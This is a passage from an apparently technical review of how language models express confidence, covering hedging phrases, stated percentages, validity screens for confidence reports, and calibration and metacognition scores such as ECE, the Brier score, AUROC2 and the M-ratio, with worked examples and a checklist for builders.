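A model might use "perhaps" in an unusual way and still use it consistently. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines marker confidence as the share of answers that are correct when a model uses a given marker. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 times, so its marker confidence was 65%. With so few answers, the underlying rate could be from about 47% to 79%.

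Duan and colleagues' method, VOCAL, extends this idea to answers with several markers. It gives each marker a value and averages the values of the markers in an answer to get the answer's score, *c*. The penalty is −log *c* if the answer is right and −log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong, and VOCAL adjusts the values to minimize the total penalty. If each answer had only one marker, the best value for a marker that appeared in *n* answers, *k* of them right, would be *k*/*n*, which is the marker confidence.

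VOCAL also pulls the values of similar phrases together to steady the estimates for rare ones. But it measures similarity by the overlap in three-part sequences, apparently of letters, so "likely" and "unlikely" count as similar. The smoothing could therefore make some estimates worse.

Duan and colleagues tested the values with AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The human table did better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that wrong answers tended to have more confident wording than right ones. VOCAL raised this to about 0.6 and usually brought smaller gains elsewhere. The models had a list of uncertainty phrases in their prompt, so the results may not apply to hedges that a model uses unprompted.

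VOCAL's values for GPT-4o on science questions are very different from human ratings. "Very likely" has a value of 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and "likely" has a value of 0. But the GPT-4o values look more like ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 1 than probabilities. All 11 published values are multiples of 1/31, up to 1 for "absolutely certain", and several phrases have the same value. The 0.68 for "almost certain" in the worked example has the same problem. The order of the phrases is safer to interpret, and it still differs from the human order, since "I think" ranks above "very likely" for GPT-4o but below it for people.

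### Whether models use hedges consistently

Confidence values learned from a model's own use of markers help only if the model keeps using those markers in the same way. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models on seven question sets, including law, medicine and school mathematics. Two of their seven measures use the coefficient of variation, which is the spread of a set of values divided by their average.

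| Measure | What it compares | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| I-AvgECE | Calibration error with marker values from the same question set | 0.08 |
| C-AvgECE | Calibration error with marker values from a different question set | 0.18 |
| NumECE | Calibration error of percentages the model states | 0.17 |
| C-AvgCV | Variation in one marker's accuracy between question sets | 0.23 |
| I-AvgCV | Variation between markers within one question set | 0.20 |
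| MRC | Whether markers keep their order between question sets (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation) | 0.21 |
| MAC | Whether a marker's accuracy follows the model's overall accuracy (1 is perfectly in step) | 0.76 |

Hedges scored better than stated percentages on familiar questions (0.08 against 0.17, where lower is better), but they had an unfair advantage. The confidence values for hedges came from graded answers, while the percentages were used exactly as the models gave them. Correcting the percentages with the same graded answers would probably close much of the gap.

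A more worrying result is that the accuracy associated with a single marker varied slightly more between question sets than accuracy varied between markers within one set. Knowing which questions a model was answering may therefore be as useful for predicting its accuracy as knowing which marker it used.

The high MAC helps explain why. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones. For "likely" to mean the same thing on both, the model has to use weaker words more often on the hard questions. Instead, the models mostly kept the same wording on harder questions, and the answers they gave with each word were correct less often.

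Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that few markers had an accuracy below 10%. That seems too strict, since a model that assigns its answer to a yes-or-no question a 10% chance of being right should give the other answer.

Accuracy may be the wrong standard when a model's wording matches its confidence but its answer is wrong. Liu and Cohan therefore replaced accuracy with intrinsic confidence, estimated from repeated samples. They define marker internal confidence as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses a given marker. They measured it for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets.

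The values again transferred poorly to new tasks. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on the same kind of questions and 0.26 on different ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its markers all meant nearly the same thing (their coefficient of variation was only 0.08), which makes the confidence behind each one easy to predict.

The order of the markers looked much more stable than in the earlier study, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But most of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed almost the same for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. For most models, then, the presence of a hedge is much more informative than the choice between "probably"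 and "possibly".

### Hedges, numbers and internal signals in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues compared hedges with three other sources of confidence: token probabilities, agreement between ten samples, and stated percentages. They tested 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi.

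Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, then hedges, then stated percentages. Calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference was not statistically significant. Differences between languages remained after adjusting for accuracy, so the higher accuracy of English answers does not fully explain the gap.

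The scoring gave hedges an advantage because it treated each hedge as a range of probabilities spread over several confidence groups, while it treated each percentage as a single point. The two calibration errors are therefore not fully comparable. The ranking also comes from fairly small models and may not hold for larger ones.

When the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options, hedges did better than the average token probability. But the two had calibration errors of 0.49 and 0.54, so neither was much use as a probability without correction.

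### Prompting for more faithful hedges

Without special instructions, models hardly hedge. *MetaFaith* tested 19 models on 10 question sets and found that they often answered very decisively even when their repeated samples disagreed. Its faithfulness score for a claim is 1 − |*d* − *c*|, where *d* is the decisiveness of the wording and *c* is the intrinsic confidence. The score for a question set weights every level of intrinsic confidence equally. A model that states everything flatly has *d* = 1, so it scores *c* on each claim and averages 0.5 for the question set. GPT-5 scored 0.46 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.48.

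Asking the models to express uncertainty helped somewhat. With the best simple prompt for each question set, GPT-5's score rose to 0.64 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 0.61. Specialised techniques, such as worked examples or step-by-step instructions, raised scores by at most 0.08 over a basic prompt.

*MetaFaith* goes further by having a language model write the instructions. A "master prompt" asks GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet for system prompts that use one of three strategies:

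- telling the model to reflect on its certainty in intermediate "meta-thoughts";
- describing the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty;
- combining that description with examples of hedging language.

The last strategy worked best in early tests. A short prompt in that style might read: "You are very good at noticing how sure you are of each statement. Let your wording show it, using phrases such as 'I'm fairly sure', 'probably' or 'this is a guess'."

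These prompts raised average faithfulness by up to 0.30 compared with using no uncertainty prompt, and by up to 0.24 compared with the basic one. The exact wording of the prompts made little difference. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the basic prompt, and models declined to answer about 2% of questions instead of 7%. Human judges preferred the new answers to the basic ones 83% of the time. Intrinsic confidence hardly changed, so the gain came from how the models worded their answers.

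However, a model can score well even if readers can't tell from its wording which claims are shaky. If it hedged every claim with a phrase worth 0.5, such as "the odds are about even", its claims would be off by 0.25 on average, and it would score 0.75, which is better than every simple prompt. Even MetaFaith's largest gain, from a start near 0.5, only reaches about 0.8, slightly above that score.

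When Liu and Cohan gave four models a prompt of this type, the intrinsic confidence behind different markers became more alike in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the coefficient of variation fell from 0.29 to 0.13. Some of MetaFaith's improvement may therefore come from more hedging overall instead of better-placed hedging. A builder who tries such a prompt should also check whether hedges become more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

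### Other reasons to hedge

People hedge for reasons that have little to do with probability. "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" can be a polite way of saying "You misunderstood it." People also hedge more with a boss or a teacher, and when a mistake would be embarrassing. Models learn from text full of such hedges and seem to hedge in the same ways.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. The link between wording and accuracy also varied widely, with confident wording sometimes going with right answers and sometimes with wrong ones. Since the questions were the same, much of the hedging came from the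 role.

The subject has a similar effect. Different markers are common in different kinds of text, and the models tended to use markers more often if they were common in ordinary text. The correlations were moderate, from 0.33 to 0.53, and the study did not have the models' own training data. Later training can have the opposite effect. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, penalise weak wording. A flat statement may therefore reflect what scored well in training as much as the model's confidence.

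Some phrases sound cautious without limiting any claim. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this "performed hesitancy" and separates it from markers that point to evidence or narrow a statement. Remarking that a question is complex is performed hesitancy, whereas "Some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory" narrows its claim. In 75 essays by models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, performed hesitancy was twice as common as in essays by people. But the models were prompted to "engage honestly with uncertainty" and the human writers were not, which may explain part of the difference. A scoring system should still ignore these phrases, because they do not lower the confidence of any particular claim.

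### When to use words and when to use numbers

A number is better for any decision that software makes, because a program can compare it with a threshold and a developer can adjust it using graded answers, without deciding what "fairly sure" means. Numbers also suit readers who need precision. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that speakers often prefer to express uncertainty in words while listeners prefer numbers, and that speakers in medicine and intelligence work prefer numbers too.

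Hedges are better than a single percentage when a long answer contains many claims and only a few are doubtful, since the percentage cannot show which ones. They also suit questions where a figure like "68%" would suggest a measurement that nobody made, whereas "probably" is clearly approximate. Readers who are uncomfortable with numbers may also misread a percentage.

A layer can use both numbers and phrases by asking the model for a number, correcting it with graded answers, and having software pick a phrase from a short fixed list based on human ratings. A corrected confidence of 0.68 would become "probable", which has that value in Duan and colleagues' table. The wording then does not depend on the model's usual phrasing or its apparent audience, though each language needs its own list.

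When hedging in the text is the only evidence of a model's confidence, the safest approach is to sort claims into hedged and unhedged and measure each group's accuracy on graded answers from the same task. Finer scores, such as one for each marker, need much more data. Even if a model uses a marker like "probably" 100 times and is right 65 times, the margin of error on its accuracy is about nine percentage points either way.

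## Checking that the reports can be scored

Before scoring a set of confidence reports, a builder should check that the reports vary and that the variation is related to which answers are right. Identical reports can look well calibrated, but they don't help find errors, and their calibration fails when the model's accuracy changes. A model that always reports 95% is overconfident on harder questions, where only half its answers are right.

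*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) gives an example of confidence reports that were well calibrated but carried little information about which answers were right. The researchers tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics. The models chose one of five confidence labels for each answer, and the researchers turned the labels into probabilities and calibrated them on graded answers. On 842 questions, these probabilities had a lower calibration error than agreement between ten samples (0.037 against 0.070). But they mostly stayed near 28%, the share of answers that were right, and agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well.

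### Saturation in small models

Confidence reports are saturated when nearly all of them are at the top of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested for this in seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Cacioli publicly registered the predictions and analysis before collecting the data. Each model answered 524 trivia questions and gave its confidence as a percentage after each answer, with no randomness in its word choice.

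On average, 91.7% of the reports were 95 or higher, ranging from 72.4% to 96.8% for individual models. Two models never reported less than 50. Cacioli had predicted that at least four of the seven models would fail a validity screen, and all seven did.

That conclusion is too harsh, because the screen counted any report of 50 or more as high confidence. The few lower reports carried some information. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 53% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, so a system that treated any report below 95 as a warning would have done a little better than chance.

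Cacioli also tried ten named categories in place of percentages. Five models that had answered most questions correctly with the percentage prompt now got fewer than 5% right, and most replies from the other two were unreadable. The prompt's wording is probably the cause. The models were told to classify their confidence in "the answer above", but there was no answer above and they were never asked to give one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, nearly the same wording comes after the model has answered, along with the question and its answer. Cacioli's result is therefore weak evidence about whether named categories work.

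### Validity scales from personality testing

Clinical personality questionnaires have a similar problem with people who answer "true" to everything or deny every fault. Two widely used ones, the MMPI-3 and the PAI, include validity scales that detect such patterns, which clinicians check before interpreting anything else. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted the scales to language models, without claiming that models have personalities. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) corrects and replaces that version.

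The corrected study covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 452 two-option questions and then chose to keep or withdraw each answer. Keeping an answer counts as high confidence and withdrawing it as low. The table illustrates the five indices with GPT-5.4, which got 424 questions right and 28 wrong.

| Index | What it measures | Warning sign | GPT-5.4 |
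|---|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers kept | 0.95 or more (confident about everything) | 17 of 28, or 0.607 |
| Fp | Share of right answers withdrawn | 0.50 or more (withdraws too much) | 53 of 424, or 0.125 |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers withdrawn | Above 0 (confidence points the wrong way) | 0.125 − 0.393 = −0.268 |
| TRIN | Share of the more common response | 0.95 or more (a warning only) | 388 of 452, or 0.858 |
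| r | Correlation between keeping an answer and being right | None, but always reported | 0.185 |

A model is Invalid if L, Fp or RBS passes its threshold by more than chance could easily explain. It is Valid only if no index is flagged and the whole 95% interval for RBS lies below zero, which means that the model's withdrawals measurably track its errors. Most other cases are Indeterminate.

Fifteen models were Valid, four were Indeterminate and one was Invalid. The Invalid model, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew 95% of its right answers. All 24 answers it kept were correct, but it discarded too many right answers to be useful as a filter. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 26 of 27. This suggests blanket confidence, but neither model made enough mistakes to confirm it. A model that keeps every wrong answer needs at least 35 of them for an Invalid verdict,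 and one with an L of exactly 0.95 needs 139. A model that is right 95% of the time would need about 700 questions to make even 35 errors. The other two Indeterminate models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no extreme pattern and no detectable link between withdrawing an answer and being wrong.

Many of these verdicts are unstable. When Cacioli repeated the screening on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got their original verdict at least 90% of the time.

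When models report confidence as percentages, the verdict also depends on the cutoff for high confidence. Cacioli screened 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. He found 24 Invalid with a cutoff of 50, but 28 or 29 Valid with a cutoff of 90 or 95. The seven small models in the trivia study might also have done better with a higher cutoff. But the standard for Valid is easy to meet. Gemma 3 12B passed with a cutoff of 95 even though its percentages ranked right answers above wrong ones only 50.5% of the time.

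A model's result can also change with the type of report. DeepSeek-R1 failed the check with keep-or-withdraw decisions but passed with percentages at a cutoff of 90, where its confidence identified errors fairly well. Builders should therefore run the check with the exact prompt, task and threshold that their product will use.

All of this screening work comes from one author, Cacioli, including *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which applies the screen again. Nobody else seems to have tested or criticised the screen yet. *Before You Interpret the Profile* had flagged four models as invalid and two more as doubtful, and described DeepSeek-R1's confidence as inverted. The inversion was a mistake, because the software had recorded 71 refusals as confident answers and then scored them as wrong. Cacioli also settled several of the new rules on the same data, so the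 verdicts describe these models but don't show that the screen works on others.

The thresholds are therefore best treated as one author's conventions. The indices are ordinary statistics with clinical names, and there is independent evidence of the problem they detect. Of the 15,000 percentages that Ghosh and colleagues collected, 13,121 were 90 or higher.

### When the wording changes

Even when a model's reported confidence varies, it may vary for the wrong reasons. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested how confidence responds to changes in language in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on four sets of short factual questions. They reworded the answering instruction in ten ways. Separately, they drew ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning.

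| Property | What changes | What confidence should do | Score for stated confidence | Score for one constant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The wording of the instruction | Stay the same | 0.98–0.99 | 1 |
| Stability | The wording of the answer, but not its meaning | Stay the same | 0.98–1.00 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | The meaning of the answer | Change | 0.03–0.08 | 0 |

The first two scores are each 1 minus the typical spread (standard deviation) of the confidence numbers. Sensitivity is roughly how much more the numbers differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

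Stated confidence looks excellent on the first two properties, but so would the reports of a model that gave 95% for everything. The low sensitivity suggests that saturation explains much of the success. Sensitivity is also flawed because it ignores direction. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama 70B scored a perfect 1 for sensitivity despite giving a confidence of 1.00 to "Convex" and 0.00 to the right answer, "Concave".

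The averages also hide some large swings in confidence on individual questions. On one question about a chemical element, Mistral 123B gave the same answer under all ten instructions, but its confidence was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five.

Rewording the confidence question matters more than rewording the task. When Xia and colleagues varied the confidence prompt, average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, a typical spread of about nine percentage points instead of one. Some of that spread arises because they used human ratings to convert phrases into probabilities. But Meyer and colleagues also found average shifts of four to eight points when they asked about the same fixed answers with equivalent prompts. With a threshold of 0.8, these shifts reversed 4% to 9% of decisions.

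Ghosh and colleagues got a much worse result when they compared the order of the reports instead of their size. Percentages had a correlation of only 0.13 with confidence labels and −0.07 with a third format, in which the model could answer or pass. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and passing scored 0. A model that is 90% sure should answer, since its expected score is 0.7, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had reported at least 90%.

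These results are compatible with the high robustness scores. If a model's reports move at random between 94 and 96, their values barely change, but their order is meaningless. A rewording test should measure both how much the reports change and whether they stay in the same order.

### Near-certainty in incompatible answers

A model may answer A with 100% confidence and, when asked the same question again, answer B with 95%. Podolak and Verma (2025) give this example in *Read Your Own Mind* and credit the finding to Xiong and colleagues. If only one answer can be right, at least one of those numbers is far too high. Xia and colleagues show a similar case in which Mistral 123B assigned a confidence of 1.00 to each of three answers with different meanings to a question about a chess tournament.

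Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used multiple-choice questions to measure the size of the problem. They presented each of the four options as the model's own answer and asked how confident the model was in it. The four numbers should add up to 100%. Across six open models, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they presented the options as the user's answers, the totals were lower but still ranged from 135% to 243%.

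*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies the same test to freely written answers. It samples several answers to a question, averages the confidence given to each distinct one, and adds up the averages. The total should be at most 1. This check can reveal overconfidence without any graded answers, but a total below 1 does not show that the confidence values are right.

### Repeated questions and unreadable replies

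*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) got identical output from some models in 40 repeated runs. It rightly treats this as evidence that the code is stable, not that a differently worded test would give the same result. Stability across repeated runs also needs checking. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that even with randomness turned off, small numerical differences and unannounced model updates can change the output. A provider may also store replies and return them again, which makes a model look more consistent than it is.

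Low repeatability limits how well confidence can predict anything. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the standard formula for this limit. If two rounds of a measure correlate at 0.40, the measure can correlate with an outcome at no more than √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the outcome is measured perfectly.

Some replies contain no usable confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked small open models for a probability after each answer. With one rewording of the task, fewer than 5% of Mistral 7B's replies had a readable number on three of the five question sets. Most of its other results were fine, so an average of 60% to 70% would have hidden the failure. Missing reports also may not be random. In the trivia study, Cacioli could not read 18.8% of the replies with right answers, compared with 10.1% of those with wrong ones.

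Grading can fail in the same way. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for written reasoning, accuracy on a set of science questions seemed to drop from at least 70% to below 20%, largely because their software looked for the answer in the wrong place.

### A checklist

These checks apply to numbers, hedges and reliability reports. The cutoffs are rules of thumb.

| Check | What to do | Warning sign | If it fails |
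|---|---|---|---|
| Format failures | Count unreadable and missing reports for each prompt, and separately for right and wrong answers | Fewer than 80% readable, the cutoff Karmakar and Chatterjee use | Fix the prompt or the software, and never fill gaps with a default value |
| Spread | Count how often each value occurs | One value, or one side of the threshold, takes 95% of reports | Try another prompt before calculating any score |
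| Cell counts | At the planned threshold, count high and low reports for right and wrong answers | Fewer than 10 right or 10 wrong answers, the minimum Cacioli uses | Grade more answers of the same kind |
| Repeatability | Ask several times about the same stored answer | Reports often cross the threshold | Average several reports |
| Rewording | Ask about the same answers in several equivalent ways | The numbers move or their order changes | Keep one wording and publish the variation |
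| Incompatible answers | Add up the average confidence in each distinct answer | A total above 100% | Use the numbers only for ranking, or ask for all the candidates in one reply |

When hedging is the measure of confidence, unhedged claims can count as high confidence and hedged claims as low. If a second model scores the wording, the builder should also run that model twice on the same text, since it may be the source of some of the variation in the scores.

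For reliability reports, both the answer and the first-order confidence have to stay fixed while the reliability prompt changes. Small cell counts also become a bigger problem. GPT-5.4 made only 28 errors in 452 questions, so splitting those errors into high and low reliability would leave at most 14 in the smaller group.

When reports fail for lack of spread, changing the prompt can help. In older data that Cacioli reanalysed, the share of Invalid results at a cutoff of 90 ranged from 19% to 60% across 17 ways of prompting. Another option is to have the model reason before it answers, if it was trained to do so. When Podolak and Verma made DeepSeek R1-32B write about 200 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning on factual questions, its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84, while its accuracy hardly changed. Anyone who tries several prompts should test the best one on new questions, because with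 enough attempts one will pass by luck.

If no prompt works, the layer needs another signal, such as agreement between samples, or a check of every answer.

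## Scoring first-order confidence

Even when confidence reports pass the validity checks, the usual scores can rank the same two models differently. To illustrate these scores, suppose a model answers 200 questions, gets 130 right, and uses three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 15 points |
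| 80% | 60 | 36 | 24 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 14 | 26 | 35% | 25 points |

### Three scores for the same answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.185.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 95% adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the total, and a wrong answer at 95% adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The total for the 200 answers is 46.65, so the Brier score is 0.233. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

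AUROC2 compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 4,936 pairs, and the two tie in 2,828. Counting each tie as half a pair gives an AUROC2 of 6,350 / 9,100, or 0.698. With only 70 wrong answers, the margin of error is about 0.07.

The Brier score mixes several things together. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the standard way to split it:

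Brier score = outcome variance + calibration − resolution

Outcome variance depends only on accuracy and is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 here. Calibration (0.036) is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Resolution (0.030) is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall 65%. It lowers the score because it makes confidence useful for finding errors. The total is again 0.233.

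In this example the calibration penalty is larger than the benefit from resolution. A model that reported 65% for every answer would therefore get a slightly better Brier score, even though its confidence would not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The table compares the original reports, the same reports lowered by 20 percentage points, and the constant 65% report.

| Score | Original reports | All 20 points lower | Always 65% |
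|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.185 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.228 |
| AUROC2 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.5 |

Lowering every report by the same amount changes ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC2, which depends only on the order of the reports. Lowering the reports too far can worsen calibration. For example, subtracting 40 points would make the model underconfident and raise ECE to 0.215.

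ECE also depends on how the builder groups the answers. After the 20-point cut, the top group is underconfident by 5 points and the bottom group is overconfident by 5. If all 200 answers are put in one group, these gaps partly cancel, and ECE drops from 0.035 to 0.015 with no change in the reports.

### Why AUROC2 depends on ability

AUROC2 ignores the overall level of confidence, but it depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on self-assessment. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses on every two-option question. Half the guesses are right by luck, and no confidence rating could separate them from the wrong ones because nothing sets them apart. When a task is easy, most errors come from the few unclear cases, which are easier to notice.

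In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared easier and harder versions of the same tasks in three large human datasets. On average, AUROC2 was about 2.3 standard deviations higher on the easiest version than on the hardest.

The same problem affects comparisons between generations of language models. For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli calculated AUROC2 for the 33 models in the multiple-choice screening study. AUROC2 rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, but most of the gain came from making fewer confident mistakes rather than from getting better at noticing them. Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than Gemma 3's.

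AUROC2 also rose, from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 correctly answered only 35% of the 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had confidently got wrong, and it was 7.9 points less confident than Opus 4.1 on the rest. Cacioli interprets this as better monitoring, but Opus 4.5 was also 7.8 points less confident on the questions it now got right, so it may simply have become more cautious about hard questions.

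AUROC2 is also imprecise for strong models, because they make few errors. GPT-5.4 had an AUROC2 of 0.54 on the formal reasoning questions, but the 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 0.63.

### From d′ to meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell two kinds of stimulus apart, and it also provides a way to correct for ability. Suppose a model has to label film reviews as positive or negative.

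1. **Evidence.** The theory assumes that each review gives the model a single number, *x*, for how positive the review seems. The values for positive and negative reviews form two overlapping bell curves with the same spread.
2. **Ability.** The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). To estimate it, take the share of positive reviews that the model labels positive (the hit rate) and the share of negative reviews that it labels positive (the false-alarm rate). Then d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Rates of 84% and 16% give 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2.
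3. **Bias.** The model answers "positive" when *x* is above a cutoff, *c*. Moving the cutoff makes one answer more common but leaves d′ the same.
4. **Confidence.** An ideal rater uses the same *x*, and gives higher confidence the further *x* lies from the cutoff. Each confidence rating covers one stretch of the line. Once d′ and all the cutoffs are known, the theory predicts how often each rating should go with right and wrong answers.
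5. **Working backwards.** Now take the model's actual ratings and find the d′ that an ideal rater would have needed to produce them. This value is meta-d′.
6. **Comparison.** The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A value of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and 0.7 means that 30% of it is lost.

These assumptions also determine the best possible AUROC2 at each level of ability. The figures below are for an ideal rater with no bias towards either answer and a very fine confidence scale.

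| d′ | Accuracy | Best possible AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

An AUROC2 of 0.66 is the best a model with a d′ of 1 can achieve, but it is poor for a model with a d′ of 2. The second model's ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal rater with a d′ of 1, so its meta-d′ is about 1 and its M-ratio about 0.5. In practice, software fits meta-d′ to the full table of ratings instead of a single AUROC2.

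The calculation requires a choice between two options, because d′ measures how well the model tells two things apart. It also assumes that the questions are about equally hard and that the cutoffs don't change. The M-ratio can exceed 1 if extra information arrives between the answer and the confidence rating, which could happen when a model reasons further before giving the rating.

### GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral on three tasks

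In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Each model received 20,000 items in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the others, and gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply.

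| Model | Task | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
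| Mistral | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were clearly below 1, so every model lost some of the available evidence. GPT-5's M-ratio was nearly the same on all three tasks, but its AUROC2 ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Most of that difference comes from the task, so someone looking only at AUROC2 might overestimate how much better GPT-5 is at judging its own answers about sentiment. Across the nine results, AUROC2 followed d′ closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9.

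In one comparison, AUROC2 and M-ratio gave opposite rankings. DeepSeek's confidence on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC2 than Mistral's on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). DeepSeek's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better because the task was easier for it, not because it made better use of its evidence.

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether a warning in the prompt would move the cutoff *c* when the models answered without giving confidence. GPT-5 gave one of the two answers less often on all three tasks when told that it carried a high risk. The other models usually did the same, but less strongly. In a few cases d′ also changed, by up to 41% for GPT-5, so a warning about risk can affect a model's ability as well as its cutoff.

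### Criticisms of the M-ratio

A model can have a good M-ratio even when its ratings are of little practical use. On the missing-"the" task, Mistral's M-ratio was 0.69, but its AUROC2 was barely above chance. An ideal rater with the same meta-d′ and a fine scale would have had an AUROC2 of about 0.64. Mistral fell short partly because it essentially used only two of the five ratings outside the sentiment task, which created many ties. The M-ratio allows for coarse ratings, but a system that uses the ratings to pick out errors still has to deal with the ties.

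Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, makes a similar objection. A rater who can reliably tell an 82% chance of being right from an 88% chance is more useful than one who groups them together, but the finer distinction does not directly raise the M-ratio. Dayan also points out that d′ does not fully describe how someone arrives at their answers. On two-choice questions, a model that knows half the answers for certain and guesses the rest gets 75% right. A model with middling evidence about every question can get the same score, but the first model's confidence could be much more informative. Factual recall may well resemble the first case.

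The M-ratio doesn't completely remove the influence of ability either. In Rahnev's data, it was about 0.2 standard deviations lower on easier tasks and slightly higher when people used the upper part of the confidence scale. It was also unstable over time. When people did the same task on different days, with 400 trials a day, the reliability of their M-ratios was only 0.42. Models may not vary from day to day as people do, but small samples are a problem for both. Even with 10,000 trials, the 95% interval for Mistral's M-ratio of 0.69 ran from 0.58 to 0.81.

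Fleming and Lau add that the cause of a low M-ratio cannot be identified from the ratio alone, because shifting cutoffs and noisy evidence both lower it. The ratio can also take extreme values when d′, its denominator, is close to zero.

### Open-ended answers

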